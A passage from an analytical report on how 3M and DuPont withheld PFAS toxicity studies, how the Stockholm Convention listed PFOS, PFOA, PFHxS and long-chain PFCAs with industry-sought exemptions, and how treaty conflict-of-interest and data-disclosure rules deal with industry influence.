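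Eight pregnancies are too few to show that PFOA caused the defects. A panel of epidemiologists that DuPont later paid for under a court settlement found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects, although it found probable links with kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other conditions. DuPont could therefore have defended its statement as literally true, but the statement still misled employees because they could not judge the risk for themselves without knowing about the two babies.

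The documents contain evidence of four of the six tactics, and suppression was the most common. Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies' influence was "marked more by the production of silence than by the manufacture of doubt". They found nothing in the archive about funding favourable research, although they list one 3M-funded study, published in 1996, that found no liver disease in exposed workers.

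A difference in public suspicion may explain the contrast with tobacco. Cigarette makers already had a public accusation to answer when they began to pay for research. For decades, hardly anyone outside the industry suspected that PFAS were harmful, and publishing reassuring studies might have drawn attention to the chemicals.

### How far ahead the companies were

According to the study's summary, the companies were forty years ahead of public health researchers. The forty years seem to run from the 1970 memo to 2011, when the epidemiologists' panel began to report. This compares unlike things, because the memo concerned toxicity in general and the panel studied disease in people. In the body of the paper, the researchers say industry had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before similar findings became public.

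The shorter figure is easier to defend, but even that lead did not apply to every hazard. In 1980, 3M's medical director reported in a published paper that the company's workers had fluorochemicals in their blood but had suffered no ill effects. During the 1980s, journals published more and more animal studies that found liver damage and tumours. A determined regulator could have begun asking questions then, and some of the answers were in the unpublished studies.

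Bilott collected the archive's documents to win a case, so they probably include the most damaging papers and leave out many routine ones. Most come from DuPont and concern PFOA, so they reveal much less about the other three groups. The researchers also expected to find the tobacco industry's tactics and searched for them by name, which could have led them to read ambiguous papers as examples of those tactics. They did report finding nothing for two of the tactics, which is some reassurance.

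Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is small, but argue that this matters little because they wanted to show that the companies used certain tactics, not how often. This argument is fair for suppression, since one hidden study is enough to establish it. It is less convincing for tactics they did not find, such as paying for favourable research, because thirty-nine documents from one lawyer's cases cannot show that 3M and DuPont never used them.

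The US Toxic Substances Control Act had required the companies to share some of this evidence, because a manufacturer must tell the EPA when it learns that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2004 the EPA took action against DuPont for failing to report what it knew about PFOA. DuPont settled by paying a $10.25 million penalty and committing $6.2 million to environmental projects. The penalty was the largest civil penalty under an American environmental law at the time, but the total settlement was less than 2 per cent of the $1 billion that DuPont earned in a year from products made with PFOA.

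Besides the size of the penalty, another weakness was that the EPA had no independent way to learn that a study existed, so it relied on the manufacturer to decide whether a result was serious enough to report. In 1991 DuPont decided it did not need to notify the agency because, on the information it had, "no health hazards exist". The EPA received the evidence for its case through a private lawsuit over pollution of a family's land.

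### PFOS, listed in 2009

Sweden nominated PFOS in 2005, the year the COP first met and set up the review committee. 3M, the largest manufacturer, had announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical because of its persistence, and had done so by 2002. It therefore had little reason to fight the nomination, though production continued elsewhere, notably in China.

The main scientific difficulty was bioaccumulation, or build-up in living tissue. A chemical usually meets the treaty's criterion if its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times its concentration in the water. This test suits older pollutants such as DDT, which collect in fat, but PFOS binds to proteins in the blood and liver. Laboratory tests in fish gave values below 5,000, so a producer could have argued that PFOS failed the criterion.

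But the treaty also allows other evidence of build-up, and the committee relied on measurements in predators such as polar bears, which carried far more PFOS than the animals they ate. The committee adopted the risk profile in 2006 and recommended a listing in 2007, and the COP listed PFOS in May 2009.

Companies that used PFOS had more to lose from a listing than its former maker. Semiconductor and photographic firms told the committee that they had no substitute for some purposes, and governments largely accommodated them. The COP put PFOS in Annex B, for restriction, instead of Annex A. It allowed PFOS for "acceptable purposes", which have no automatic end date, including photographic coatings, some semiconductor processes, aircraft hydraulic fluid, firefighting foam and baits for leaf-cutting ants. Some other uses, including carpets, leather and paper packaging, received specific exemptions,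 which expire.

Governments have since withdrawn most of these permissions. In 2019 the COP kept only the ant baits as an acceptable purpose, and allowed time-limited exemptions for some metal plating and for firefighting foam in installed systems. The semiconductor and photographic industries had said in 2009 that they could not yet manage without PFOS. They lost their permissions in 2019, which suggests that they eventually could.

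### PFOA, listed in 2019

The European Union nominated PFOA in 2015, ten years after Sweden nominated PFOS. PFOA passed the committee's screening that October (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 19–23 October 2015*, 2015). The committee debated the science in depth in September 2016.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–23 September 2016* (2016) records objections from three observers. A Russian observer raised concerns about bioaccumulation and about how long PFOA lasts in soil. A Chinese observer questioned whether PFOA travels by air or by water and called the evidence for transport by water unclear. He also argued that the committee had not clearly defined which related compounds a listing would cover. An Indian observer raised the lack of workable alternatives.

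Governments raised these objections, which were reasonable given how unusual the chemical is. Fish excrete PFOA fairly quickly, so the standard test gives low values, but in people half of it takes two to four years to leave the blood. PFOA dissolves in water and can travel with ocean currents. Many of its precursors also evaporate, travel through the air and turn into PFOA far from their source, which a committee would miss if it looked only at PFOA itself.

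The dispute over whether to include related compounds had the largest commercial consequences. If the listing had covered PFOA alone, companies could have kept selling precursors that turn into it. Austria wanted precursors included because of their large share of the market. Australia submitted a paper concluding that some fluorinated polymers also release such compounds. The International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN), a campaign group, asked the committee to cover the "full suite" of related compounds. IPEN also described several legal actions over PFOA and told members that industry had known about its effects and not disclosed them, so some of what the lawsuits had uncovered reached the treaty's experts.

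The committee settled all three points within the week. It adopted a risk profile that defines PFOA-related substances as any that degrade to PFOA, including salts and polymers with a certain chemical group. Its members did not need to know exactly how much PFOA travels by each route, because measurements in remote places already showed that PFOA gets there. When the COP listed PFOA, it left out the largest fluorinated plastics, such as Teflon, which do not break down into PFOA under natural conditions.

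Manufacturers had more influence over what governments knew about substitutes. The FluoroCouncil, a trade association of fluorochemical companies, contributed the chapters on uses and alternatives to an international review of PFAS that Scheringer and Wang prepared for the OECD and the UN Environment Programme. Germany contributed the chapter on the scientific evidence. CFC makers had a role similar to the FluoroCouncil's in the 1980s.

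But companies in the industry had different interests in exemptions. The committee recommended listing PFOA in Annex A with a set of exemptions, which it narrowed over two meetings. It sent the result to the COP in the Stockholm Convention's *Recommendation by the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee to list perfluorooctanoic acid* (2018). At the COP in 2019, governments also considered exemptions that the committee had not recommended, for making two plastics, PTFE and PVDF. *NGO Comments on EU Draft PFOA Law* (2019) reports that the FluoroCouncil was one of the strongest opponents of these exemptions.

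The association's position makes commercial sense. American manufacturers had removed PFOA from their products and emissions by the end of 2015, and could make PTFE without it. An exemption would have helped competitors that still used the older process. DuPont had wanted common rules for CFC producers in the 1980s for much the same reason. Firms that have already paid to replace a chemical can come to support a strict listing, though perhaps only for as long as it suits them.

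The COP granted the exemptions anyway, for uses such as filter membranes and industrial seals. It also exempted some semiconductor manufacturing, photographic coatings, protective clothing for workers, implanted medical devices and firefighting foam. The medical exemption was poorly justified. According to *NGO Comments on EU Draft PFOA Law*, supporters of the exemption said only that unnamed devices might contain PFOA left over from making PTFE, although approved devices made without PFOA were widely available. The document comes from campaigners who opposed the exemption, but supporters could have answered them by naming a device that needed the exemption.

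### PFHxS and the long-chain acids, listed in 2022 and 2025

Norway nominated PFHxS in 2017. Some companies had used it in place of PFOS, so listing PFOS had increased the need to list PFHxS. A study of retired 3M workers found that the amount of PFHxS in their blood took about eight years on average to fall by half, longer than for PFOS or PFOA. This human evidence strengthened the case for listing because it made it hard to argue that PFHxS did not build up, regardless of the results of tests in fish.

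The committee adopted the risk profile for PFHxS in 2018 and recommended a listing without exemptions in 2019. The COP accepted that recommendation unchanged in June 2022. In the press release *EcoWaste Coalition Hails Global Ban on Highly Toxic Chemical PFHxS* (HRonlinePH, 2022), Sara Brosche of IPEN said the decision would protect firefighters, who have some of the highest exposures. She also called for a ban on all PFAS.

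PFHxS was listed without exemptions, which suggests that few companies still depended on it enough to defend it. 3M had stopped making it along with PFOS. The science was no simpler than for PFOS and PFOA, so the market probably explains why PFHxS had no exemptions.

Canada nominated the long-chain PFCAs in 2021. They passed screening in January 2022, and the committee adopted a risk profile that September. In between, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) invited comments on the draft profile for eight weeks, which gave companies an opportunity to dispute the science. ECHA's *Comments on the draft risk profile* (2022) records that it received none. Companies may have written to the committee by other routes, but a manufacturer determined to contest the evidence would almost certainly have commented here too.

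Interest grew at the next stage, when the committee considered the cost of controls and the need for exemptions. Its draft evaluation of June 2023 came with a draft list of the chemicals it would cover and a set of comments with the drafters' replies. Britain's environment ministry also collected comments on the draft (Defra, 2023). In October 2023 the committee adopted the evaluation but asked for more work on exemptions, and in September 2024 it defined them more precisely. They mainly concerned semiconductors in spare parts for discontinued petrol and diesel vehicles.

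The COP listed the long-chain PFCAs in May 2025, with exemptions. The European Union has since applied the decision through a regulation that adds PFCAs with 9 to 21 carbon atoms to its list of persistent pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants* (2026).

### How long the reviews took

The table compares the four reviews with the committee's ten-year review of short-chain chlorinated paraffins. Most of the dates come from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's meeting reports.

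| Chemical | Nominated | Risk profile adopted | Listing recommended | Listed | Years from nomination to listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2009 | 4 |
| PFOA | 2015 | 2016 | 2017, exemptions revised 2018 | 2019 | 4 |
| PFHxS | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 5 |
| Long-chain PFCAs | 2021 | 2022 | 2023, exemptions revised 2024 | 2025 | 4 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 11 |

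Four years is about as fast as the procedure allows for these chemicals. The committee normally meets once a year, in the autumn, and needs at least three meetings to finish a review. The COP normally meets in the spring of odd-numbered years. A chemical nominated in mid-2015 can therefore complete its review in autumn 2017 and reach the COP in 2019. All four PFAS nominations also came in odd-numbered years. PFHxS took a year longer because the pandemic postponed the COP's decisions on chemicals from 2021 to 2022.

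Arguments about the science hardly delayed the four PFAS listings. None of them spent an extra year at the risk profile stage. The committee spent an extra year on exemptions for PFOA and another on exemptions for the long-chain PFCAs, but no COP met in either year, so the extra work delayed neither listing.

The case of short-chain chlorinated paraffins shows that doubt can delay a review in the same committee. They spent nine years at a stage that each PFAS cleared in about one. In 2009 the committee kept them there for another year. In 2010 it set up a working group to discuss how the criteria applied, planned to wait for a study of toxic interactions, and postponed the next discussion until 2012. Each delay may have been reasonable, but together they took longer than the entire review of PFOS or PFOA.

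Leading makers of PFOS and PFOA had left the market before the reviews of those chemicals began, whereas the chlorinated paraffins were still a large business, with major production in China. The lawsuits had also made much of the evidence on PFOA public. The PFAS reviews might have gone more slowly if 3M had still been selling PFOS in 2005. Their speed is therefore weak evidence that a committee would move as quickly on a product its makers intended to keep selling.

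### What the concealment cost

For most of the time the companies withheld studies, there was no treaty. Governments opened negotiations on the Stockholm Convention in 1997 and adopted it in 2001. Until then, withholding studies could delay national controls but not a listing. Comparing the companies' lead of 21 years or more with a four-year review therefore does not show that silence delayed the listings five times as much as argument did.

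By concealing their results, 3M and DuPont may have kept PFAS off the original list. Governments had identified the first twelve pollutants as candidates by the mid-1990s, all of them chlorinated chemicals with long public records of harm. PFOS was not a serious candidate because scientists had considered PFAS biologically inactive until around 2000. If the companies had published their results as they obtained them, regulators might have restricted PFOS and PFOA in the 1980s, and negotiators might have included them in the 2001 list, eight years before PFOS was added.

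That would put the delay for PFOS at up to eight years, twice the length of its review. However, the estimate depends on several assumptions, including that governments would have acted sooner if publication had come earlier. They might not have. The negotiators chose chemicals that many countries had already banned or restricted, and some of those bans came decades after the first evidence of harm.

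Concealment explains less of the delay for PFOA. The EPA had taken action against DuPont by 2004, and the epidemiologists' panel began reporting in 2011, but the EU did not nominate PFOA until 2015. One other cause was a voluntary programme that the EPA agreed with eight companies in 2006 to phase out PFOA by 2015, which reduced pressure for a treaty listing. The EU also took years to prepare its own restriction. The panel needed time to study tens of thousands of people, though some of that work would have been unnecessary if the companies had begun it in 1980.

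Nominating PFAS one group at a time also caused delay. The long-chain PFCAs were nominated sixteen years after PFOS, and each listing left manufacturers free to switch to a closely related chemical. Grouping a chemical with its precursors, as the committee did with PFOA, prevents some of these substitutions. IPEN's proposal to ban all PFAS would prevent the rest, but the treaty's criteria would still apply, and thousands of variants have little data of their own.

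Concealment therefore probably delayed the listing of PFOS more than argument did, but this is uncertain for the other PFAS. The case is stronger that concealment did more than argument to increase exposure. Companies sold PFAS for decades while few people outside the industry knew of a hazard, and because the chemicals do not degrade, even a prompt listing could not have recovered what had already been released.

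### Exemptions after the science was settled

Industry sought exemptions without waiting for its scientific arguments to fail. The 2009 listing of PFOS had many exemptions, as did the 2019 listing of PFOA, while the 2022 listing of PFHxS had none. The exemptions corresponded to the commercial value of the remaining uses. A company that needs a chemical for one process has little reason to dispute the chemical's toxicology if it can get an exemption for that process.

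The PFOA listing took effect in December 2020 with a five-year exemption for firefighting foam in installed systems, such as those at fuel depots. The COP extended the exemption in May 2025, before it was due to end that December. *Chlorpyrifos and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids added to persistent organic pollutants*, by the compliance consultancy CIRS Group, reports that South Korea had asked to continue using PFOA and PFOS in fixed and mobile systems. Under the treaty's general rule, the extension for PFOA can run until December 2030 at the latest, ten years after the listing took effect.

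The extension has a practical case, because operators have to drain and clean their tanks and pipes, and may have to change equipment, before a different foam will work reliably in a fuel fire. Under the exemption, nobody may use the foam for training, and operators must contain what they release. However, governments had known since 2019 when the exemption would end. Campaigners also point out that fluorine-free foams exist. The COP gave no exemption for PFHxS, another ingredient of older foams.

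In September 2025, committee members disagreed about the exemptions that the COP had granted that May without their recommendation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon welcomed the COP's flexibility and said the committee had disregarded some well-supported requests. A South African observer said the COP appeared to have undone the committee's work, and wanted any government seeking an exemption to show that it had assessed several alternatives. The chair, Peter Dawson, said the parties had the right to grant further exemptions, but noted that the committee had had little time to examine all the uses.

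An exemption applies to a country only if its government registers for it, so companies can make their case again after a listing. In February 2026 South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment (2026) published the 2025 decisions and gave interested parties 30 days to comment. It said it would then apply for any exemptions the country needed. Such a notice can reveal real needs that nobody mentioned during the review, but it can also encourage firms to request exemptions just in case, since asking takes little effort.

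The committee now spends part of each year on chemicals that governments have already listed. In 2025 it adopted terms of reference for reviewing the remaining PFOS exemptions and an exemption that allows companies to make a pharmaceutical ingredient from a PFOA-related compound. Both reviews were on its agenda for 21 to 25 September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Before the meeting, the secretariat had circulated a draft report on alternatives to PFOS for comment, as governments were still considering whether the chemical was needed 17 years after listing it.

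The same agenda included the lists of individual compounds covered by the PFOA, PFHxS and long-chain PFCA listings. These lists are indicative, and the definition in the annex decides whether a compound is covered. But an entry can matter a great deal in practice, because a customs officer or purchasing manager is more likely to look up a registration number than to interpret a chemical definition.

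Britain invited comments on the draft lists before the meeting. In its reply to Defra, AGC Chemicals Europe, a fluorochemical manufacturer, proposed additional wording for the long-chain list's entry on "perfluoro compounds" with 5 to 18 carbon atoms. The request may be reasonable, because the listed acids have at least nine carbon atoms and the entry includes shorter chains. The company asked about the scope of the listing, as the Chinese observer had for PFOA in 2016, but it did so after governments had agreed that the chemicals were harmful.

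## Rules on conflicts of interest and industry data in chemical reviews, 2004 to 2026

Companies usually know more about their chemicals than the experts who review them for a treaty. The review committees of the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions need some of that knowledge, especially about who uses a chemical and what could replace it. They also need protection from the companies' influence. Both treaties adopted conflict-of-interest rules at their first COPs, in 2004 and 2005, but the rules apply only to committee members. Most of the tactics that tobacco, asbestos and PFAS companies used did not involve members of a treaty's review committee.

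### How the Rotterdam rule works

In 2000, while an interim committee was reviewing chemicals for the Rotterdam Convention, governments asked the secretariat how other expert bodies dealt with conflicts of interest. According to UNEP/FAO's *Procedures and forms used to address matters such as conflict of interest* (2001), the secretariat contacted at least thirteen international organisations and treaty secretariats, but only three supplied any procedures.

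The Montreal Protocol's technology panel accepted experts who worked for industry, as long as they disclosed this, because the panel believed it could not judge substitutes properly without them. At the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization, the director-general could refuse to appoint an expert with a conflict, or ask the expert to stay out of a particular debate. The Rotterdam secretariat could not simply copy that arrangement, because governments choose the committee's members and the Conference of the Parties appoints them.

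Decision RC-1/7, which the COP adopted in 2004, gives governments the main responsibility for preventing conflicts of interest, probably because a secretariat that works for governments can hardly overrule one of them about its own expert.

Under the Rotterdam Convention's *Declaration of conflicts of interest*, a government that is considering an expert for the committee tells that person to expect a declaration form. The secretariat sends the form through the government, which returns it once the expert has filled it in. The government must also exercise "due diligence" in its choice. Every member must sign the declaration before taking part in the committee's work. The secretariat keeps the forms and can share them with the COP, its subsidiary bodies and its Bureau (a small group of elected officers), but the public has no right to see them.

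### What happens when a conflict comes to light

The Stockholm committee's rule, decision SC-1/8, shares much of the Rotterdam wording, including the provisions that give governments the main responsibility and limit who sees the forms. The Stockholm Convention's *Rules of procedure for preventing and dealing with conflicts of interest* also sets out in detail what experts must declare and what can happen as a result.

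Members disclose their interests every year. They declare any current patents or shares connected with the subject under review. They also declare any jobs, consultancies, paid research and grants from the previous four years that came from a commercial body with an interest in the subject. Members must declare the same interests for their partner and for the unit where they work, so a toxicologist must report a grant to their department even if they received none of it. Members name the company and the kind of interest but need not give amounts.

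If a form raises doubts before an appointment, the secretariat discusses them with the government and the expert, and can refer the matter to the Bureau. The Bureau makes a recommendation, which the government can dispute before the COP. If a conflict arises later, the secretariat first speaks to the expert and, where appropriate, to the government. The Bureau can then recommend a temporary suspension from some or all of the committee's work, but only the COP can impose it, at its next session.

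The COP usually meets only every two years, so a member with a serious conflict could attend one more committee meeting, perhaps two, before anyone had the power to suspend them. The secretariat's 2001 proposal for the Rotterdam committee would have been faster, because the secretariat would have asked the review committee itself to suspend the member.

The larger weakness is that the rule depends on governments that may have their own interest in preventing a listing. The declaration form covers ties to commercial bodies, so an environment ministry official from a country with a large asbestos mine would have nothing to declare on that ground alone, even if a listing might reduce the government's revenue. The rule also applies only to the committee. Governments have kept chrysotile asbestos off the Rotterdam list at the Conference of the Parties, where delegates make no such declaration.

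The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has stricter rules. Its *Prevention and Management of potential Conflicts of Interest* (2024) requires it to publish committee members' declarations of interest, which go back five years. At each meeting, the chair asks members to declare any interest in agenda items, and the minutes record their answers and any restrictions. For five years after leaving a company, a member cannot vote on decisions that affect the company's legal rights or obligations.

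ECHA can apply its exclusion criteria directly to members appointed by its own management board, such as those on the committee on risk assessment, but the criteria are only guidelines for members appointed by national governments. The Rotterdam secretariat faced the same problem in 2001.

### Observers from industry

The Stockholm rule does not mention observers, although they can speak in meetings, comment on drafts and supply data. The Rotterdam committee's September 2025 meeting drew 26 members, 43 people from governments and 18 people from nine observer organisations, according to IISD (2025).

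Declarations from a trade association would add little, because everyone knows whose interests it represents. ECHA applies the same reasoning to companies that attend to defend their own case. It does not ask them for a declaration but holds them to a code of conduct. A declaration would be more useful from an academic or consultant who speaks as an independent expert but has a manufacturer as a client.

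Observers without a vote can affect the official record. In 2015, governments and other interested parties at an international conference on chemicals considered a report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Health Organization (WHO) on chemicals that disrupt hormones. *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (Schäffer, Groh and colleagues, 2023) describes how everyone except the industry groups welcomed it. Three business associations, including the International Council of Chemical Associations, insisted that the meeting report include a footnote saying that the UNEP-WHO report's methods and conclusions remained contentious among certain scientific groups. A company could then cite a United Nations document as evidence that scientists disagreed.

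### Why committees want industry's information

Supporters of a larger role for industry argue that the committees cannot do their work without it. Outside scientists can measure whether a chemical persists in a lake, but they seldom know which adhesive in an aircraft contains it or whether a substitute has passed the safety tests.

The Stockholm committee often gets too little of this information. In September 2025 Timo Seppälä, the committee's Finnish member, said that several industry sectors were not taking part in its work, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. He also recalled an evaluation that had left out data that industry held, and called for a better process. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, said that information from end users was hard to collect, sometimes because of national policies. The committee adopted a decision on collecting such information. Ways to improve its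 collection were on the agenda again in September 2026, according to Allan's preview of that meeting.

### UV-328 and the aircraft

The best example for this side is UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from ultraviolet light. During the Stockholm committee's review, the airline industry gave an assurance that it was already switching to alternatives for the sealant tapes and adhesives that contained UV-328. The committee understood that the switch would be complete before a listing took effect. Governments listed UV-328 in 2023 without an exemption for those uses.

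The assurance was wrong, because UV-328 turned up in tapes and adhesives on nearly 4,000 aircraft due for delivery to airlines in more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained only 8 or 9 grams, or roughly 35 kilograms in total, but a country bound by the listing could not accept one without breaking the treaty.

Some governments avoided the problem by rejecting the listing. The UN notice *Ethiopia* (2025) records that on 25 February 2025, a day before the listing took effect, the Ethiopian government said it could not currently accept it. In total, 36 countries opted out, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 1 May 2025* (2025). They can keep using UV-328 in any product, so a mistake about a few grams of adhesive weakened the controls on all its other uses.

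Ethiopia then asked the COP to reopen the listing and add an exemption for aircraft. The European Union supported the exemption to allow time to find alternatives and use up certain spare parts, but wanted it to be "as short as possible", according to the Council of the EU.

Campaign groups opposed the exemption. IPEN (2025) argued that it would penalise companies that had already paid for safer alternatives and would encourage others to seek new uses for listed chemicals. It also noted that nobody had applied to use UV-328 in the European Economic Area since the EU began to require permission. That is weak evidence about aircraft, because the EU's permit system does not apply to a substance inside an imported product. Giulia Carlini of the Center for International Environmental Law said in an interview that airlines' economic interests appeared to be behind the proposal (Krishnamurthy, 2025,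 *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*). The airlines stood to gain, but that does not show that anyone deliberately misled the committee.

Instead of granting an exemption, delegates considered asking the review committee for an assessment or relying on a treaty provision for articles already in use. Some worried that an exemption would encourage companies to bypass the committee and go to the COP. The COP granted the exemption in May 2025 and added polyurethane coatings to Ethiopia's original request. The exemption, set out in the United Nations' *Amendment to Annex A on the listing of UV-328* (2025), covers tapes, adhesives and coatings in systems ranging from aircraft interiors to flight controls.

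The COP limited the exemption to use, not production, and it expires by the end of 2030. Governments that rely on it must report each year, where feasible, on how much they use and how the phase-out is going, and the review committee will assess their reports. The COP also strongly urged governments not to add exemptions this way again, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

The UV-328 case shows that a committee can make a serious mistake when it lacks accurate information about a product. It gives weaker support for a larger industry role, because the airline industry took part in the review. An expert from an aircraft manufacturer might have noticed the adhesive, but could also have repeated the association's assurance. The committee had no way to check that assurance, and the association faced no penalty under the treaty for being wrong.

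A rule against exemptions for uses that companies failed to disclose in time would give them a reason to check their products. But in this case, airlines and their governments would have borne much of the cost of their suppliers' mistake.

### How reliable industry's data are

Schäffer and colleagues reject the argument that companies need a direct role in assessments because they hold data. A company can provide its data as an observer while other people write the assessment. The researchers also question how much of their data companies share, and how good it is.

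Developmental neurotoxicity studies test whether exposure before or soon after birth harms the brain. Pesticide companies withheld 9 of 35 such studies from EU authorities, although the law required them to disclose every study they had performed. Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, two researchers in Sweden, discovered the omissions by comparing companies' submissions in the United States and Europe. Seven of the nine withheld studies could have changed the outcome of the EU's assessments.

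"Could have" is an important qualification, since a regulator might have read a study and reached the same conclusion. The comparison was also limited to studies that companies had given to another regulator, so it would have missed any study that a company had shown to nobody.

The EU's registration system for industrial chemicals has a different problem. Under a regulation called REACH, companies must submit a file of safety data for each chemical they make or import in quantity. The properties they have to report, such as toxicity to fish, are called endpoints. Schäffer and colleagues cite three evaluations of these files.

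| Files checked | Volume of each chemical per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,932 | Over 1,000 tonnes | One file met the requirements for every endpoint |
| 1,814 | Over 1,000 tonnes | 12 to 61% of data sets, depending on the endpoint, lacked basic data or needed amendment |
| 500 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | At least 24% of the endpoint entries checked did not comply |

The first result is less serious than it sounds, because a file with one gap counts the same as a file with ten. The second evaluation focused on entries where companies had left out a standard test or offered other evidence instead, which the law sometimes allows. None of the three shows that companies hid results. But a missing test can delay a listing as much as a hidden one, because it may leave a government without the data it needs for a nomination.

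There is also evidence that industry-sponsored studies of pesticides reach more favourable conclusions. Bero, who co-wrote the tobacco study, and colleagues examined 39 studies of the weedkiller atrazine. Half of the industry-sponsored studies concluded that atrazine did not harm reproduction or development in animals, compared with 18 per cent of the others. The difference is much smaller than for passive smoking, and the sample is small.

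The contrast was sharper in Brazil. Rocha and Grisolia looked at tests that private laboratories ran to register 247 pesticide products. None of the tests for genetic damage, cancer or harm to reproduction found a toxic effect, but 84 per cent of published studies of the same pesticides by researchers at public institutions found toxic effects.

Concealment or poor testing could explain some of that gap, but so could journals' preference for positive results, which Schäffer and colleagues acknowledge also affects research without industry funding. Academic scientists may also test different doses, or effects that the official tests do not measure. Still, the Brazilian authorities relied entirely on studies submitted by the companies or carried out by private laboratories, so they had no independent results for comparison.

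Even sound data may be hard to use, because companies can claim that a study contains confidential business information. Under a voluntary global framework on chemicals that industry helped to run, health and safety information was not supposed to be confidential, but an evaluation of the framework raised strong concerns about how little companies shared.

Schäffer and colleagues argue that a global scientific panel will need fewer laboratory tests of single chemicals and more information on pollution trends, human exposure, production and use. This part of the case against industry's data is less convincing because, although public bodies can measure pollution and exposure, companies are often the main source of information on production and use.

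### Study notification in the European Union

The EU has tried to stop companies from withholding unfavourable studies. In 2017 more than a million people petitioned for a ban on the weedkiller glyphosate and for changes to how companies supply evidence on pesticides. The EU responded in 2019 with a regulation on transparency in food safety, which introduced a duty called study notification. The duty covers products that need a scientific opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) before they go on sale, including pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops.

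Before a company starts a study to support an application, it must tell EFSA the study's title, scope, laboratory, and planned start and end dates. Laboratories in the EU must notify EFSA of the same study separately. When the application arrives, EFSA compares the studies in it with its register to see whether the company has left out a study it started or included one it never registered.

If an application relies on a study that the company did not register, and the company has no valid reason, EFSA will not accept the application. The company can register the study late and apply again, but EFSA does not begin checking the new application until six months after the late registration. If a company leaves out a study that it did register, the same delay applies, starting on the day it submits the study. If EFSA discovers the omission during its assessment, it suspends the assessment until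 six months after the missing data arrive.

The penalty is therefore lost time, which matters to a company that wants to sell a new product. The duty to notify a study also arises before anyone knows the result, so a company cannot excuse its silence by saying that it found the result unimportant. The American rule that DuPont broke leaves room for that excuse.

The duty to register studies covers only those that companies commission to support an EU application, so a company that tests a pesticide only for the American market need not register the study with EFSA. Companies had sent the nine missing neurotoxicity studies to the American regulator. A separate duty to disclose all relevant studies still applies, but companies had not complied with it in those nine cases. The registration duty also excludes industrial chemicals such as PFAS, which come under REACH, where there is no equivalent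 register.

The public also has limited access to the register. EFSA publishes the details of a notified study only after it has received the application and decided what to disclose from the studies in it. If a company abandons a product because of an alarming result and never applies, the public will not learn about the study from EFSA, even though the result might matter for a related chemical that another company sells.

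The results so far are hard to judge. The duty has applied since 27 March 2021 and does not cover studies that companies commissioned earlier, on which many pesticide reviews still rely. A fall in the number of withheld studies would be a good measure of success only if someone kept looking for them, because a low number could mean either that companies are complying or that nobody has searched.

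### The new chemicals panel and the proposed auditor

In 2022 governments agreed to create an intergovernmental panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, similar to the one that assesses climate research. The panel would produce scientific assessments for governments but not decide on treaty listings. Its assessments could still affect listings, because a government might use one to support a nomination or to argue that the evidence is weak. Governments formally established the panel in June 2025 and left the details of its conflict-of-interest policy to its plenary, the meeting of its member governments.

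Schäffer and colleagues published their proposals for that policy in 2023, during the negotiations. They wanted to bar experts with a conflict of interest from writing assessments or making decisions, but let them contribute as observers. This would be stricter than the climate panel's policy, which allows an author with a conflict to continue in exceptional circumstances if their contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict.

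The proposal depends on how the new panel defines a conflict. The climate panel distinguishes a conflict from a bias, so a scientist who would make money from a pesticide ban has a conflict, but one who only believes that the pesticide is dangerous does not. Schäffer and colleagues want to keep this distinction because companies often try to discredit public scientists by saying that those scientists have interests too. They also note that the climate panel's policy does not make clear whether a benefit to an expert's employer counts as a conflict, and recommend that the new panel clarify this.

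A critic could object that this definition suits the people who propose it. Their co-authors include staff of Greenpeace's research laboratories and the Center for International Environmental Law, which both campaign on chemicals. The co-authors disclose these affiliations, and a campaigner seldom gains as directly from an assessment as a manufacturer does. But if a benefit to the employer counts, the panel would also have to consider the benefit to a campaign group that raises money on the issue.

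Their most original proposal is an independent audit team. It would check whether the panel was following its own conflict-of-interest rules, report any breaches and recommend corrections to the governing body. It would also check whether finished assessments were impartial and scientifically sound. The auditors could choose assessments at random or in rotation, to avoid holding up the panel's work.

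The first task would meet a need because the treaty committees rely on governments to check their own nominees. An auditor could, for example, compare an expert's declaration with published funding statements without waiting for the secretariat to notice a problem.

Auditing the content of an assessment is riskier, because a company that disliked a conclusion could press the auditors to reopen it, much as tobacco companies used procedural challenges against an American assessment of second-hand smoke. Schäffer and colleagues recognise the danger and say audits should not cause undue delay, but do not explain who would appoint the auditors. If the governments that nominate the experts also chose the auditors, the auditors might be reluctant to criticise them.

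An auditor could notice that an assessment relied heavily on sponsored studies, but could not detect a study that its sponsor had not disclosed. To detect such studies, the panel would need access to a register like EFSA's that covered many more chemicals and countries.

### Which tactics the rules cover

The table compares the tactics from the earlier cases with the rules in force. It leaves out proposals such as the auditor.

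| Tactic | Rule that meets it | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Placing an expert with company ties on a review committee | Declarations under the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions | The public cannot see them, and governments check their own nominees |
| Withholding an unwelcome study | EU study notification; the American duty to report substantial risks | Industrial chemicals in the EU, and studies for other markets |
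| Submitting only the favourable studies | EU study notification | Studies published outside an application |
| Demanding more proof than the treaty requires | Stockholm's clause on scientific uncertainty, with majority voting | The committee can still defer its decision |
| Blocking a listing whatever the evidence | Majority voting under the Stockholm Convention | Rotterdam listings still need consensus |
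| Lobbying officials directly or through trade associations | Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty | The chemical treaties have no equivalent |
| Giving late or wrong information about substitutes | None | The COP's 2025 request not to reopen listings carries no penalty |
| Paying for research on a convenient question | None | |
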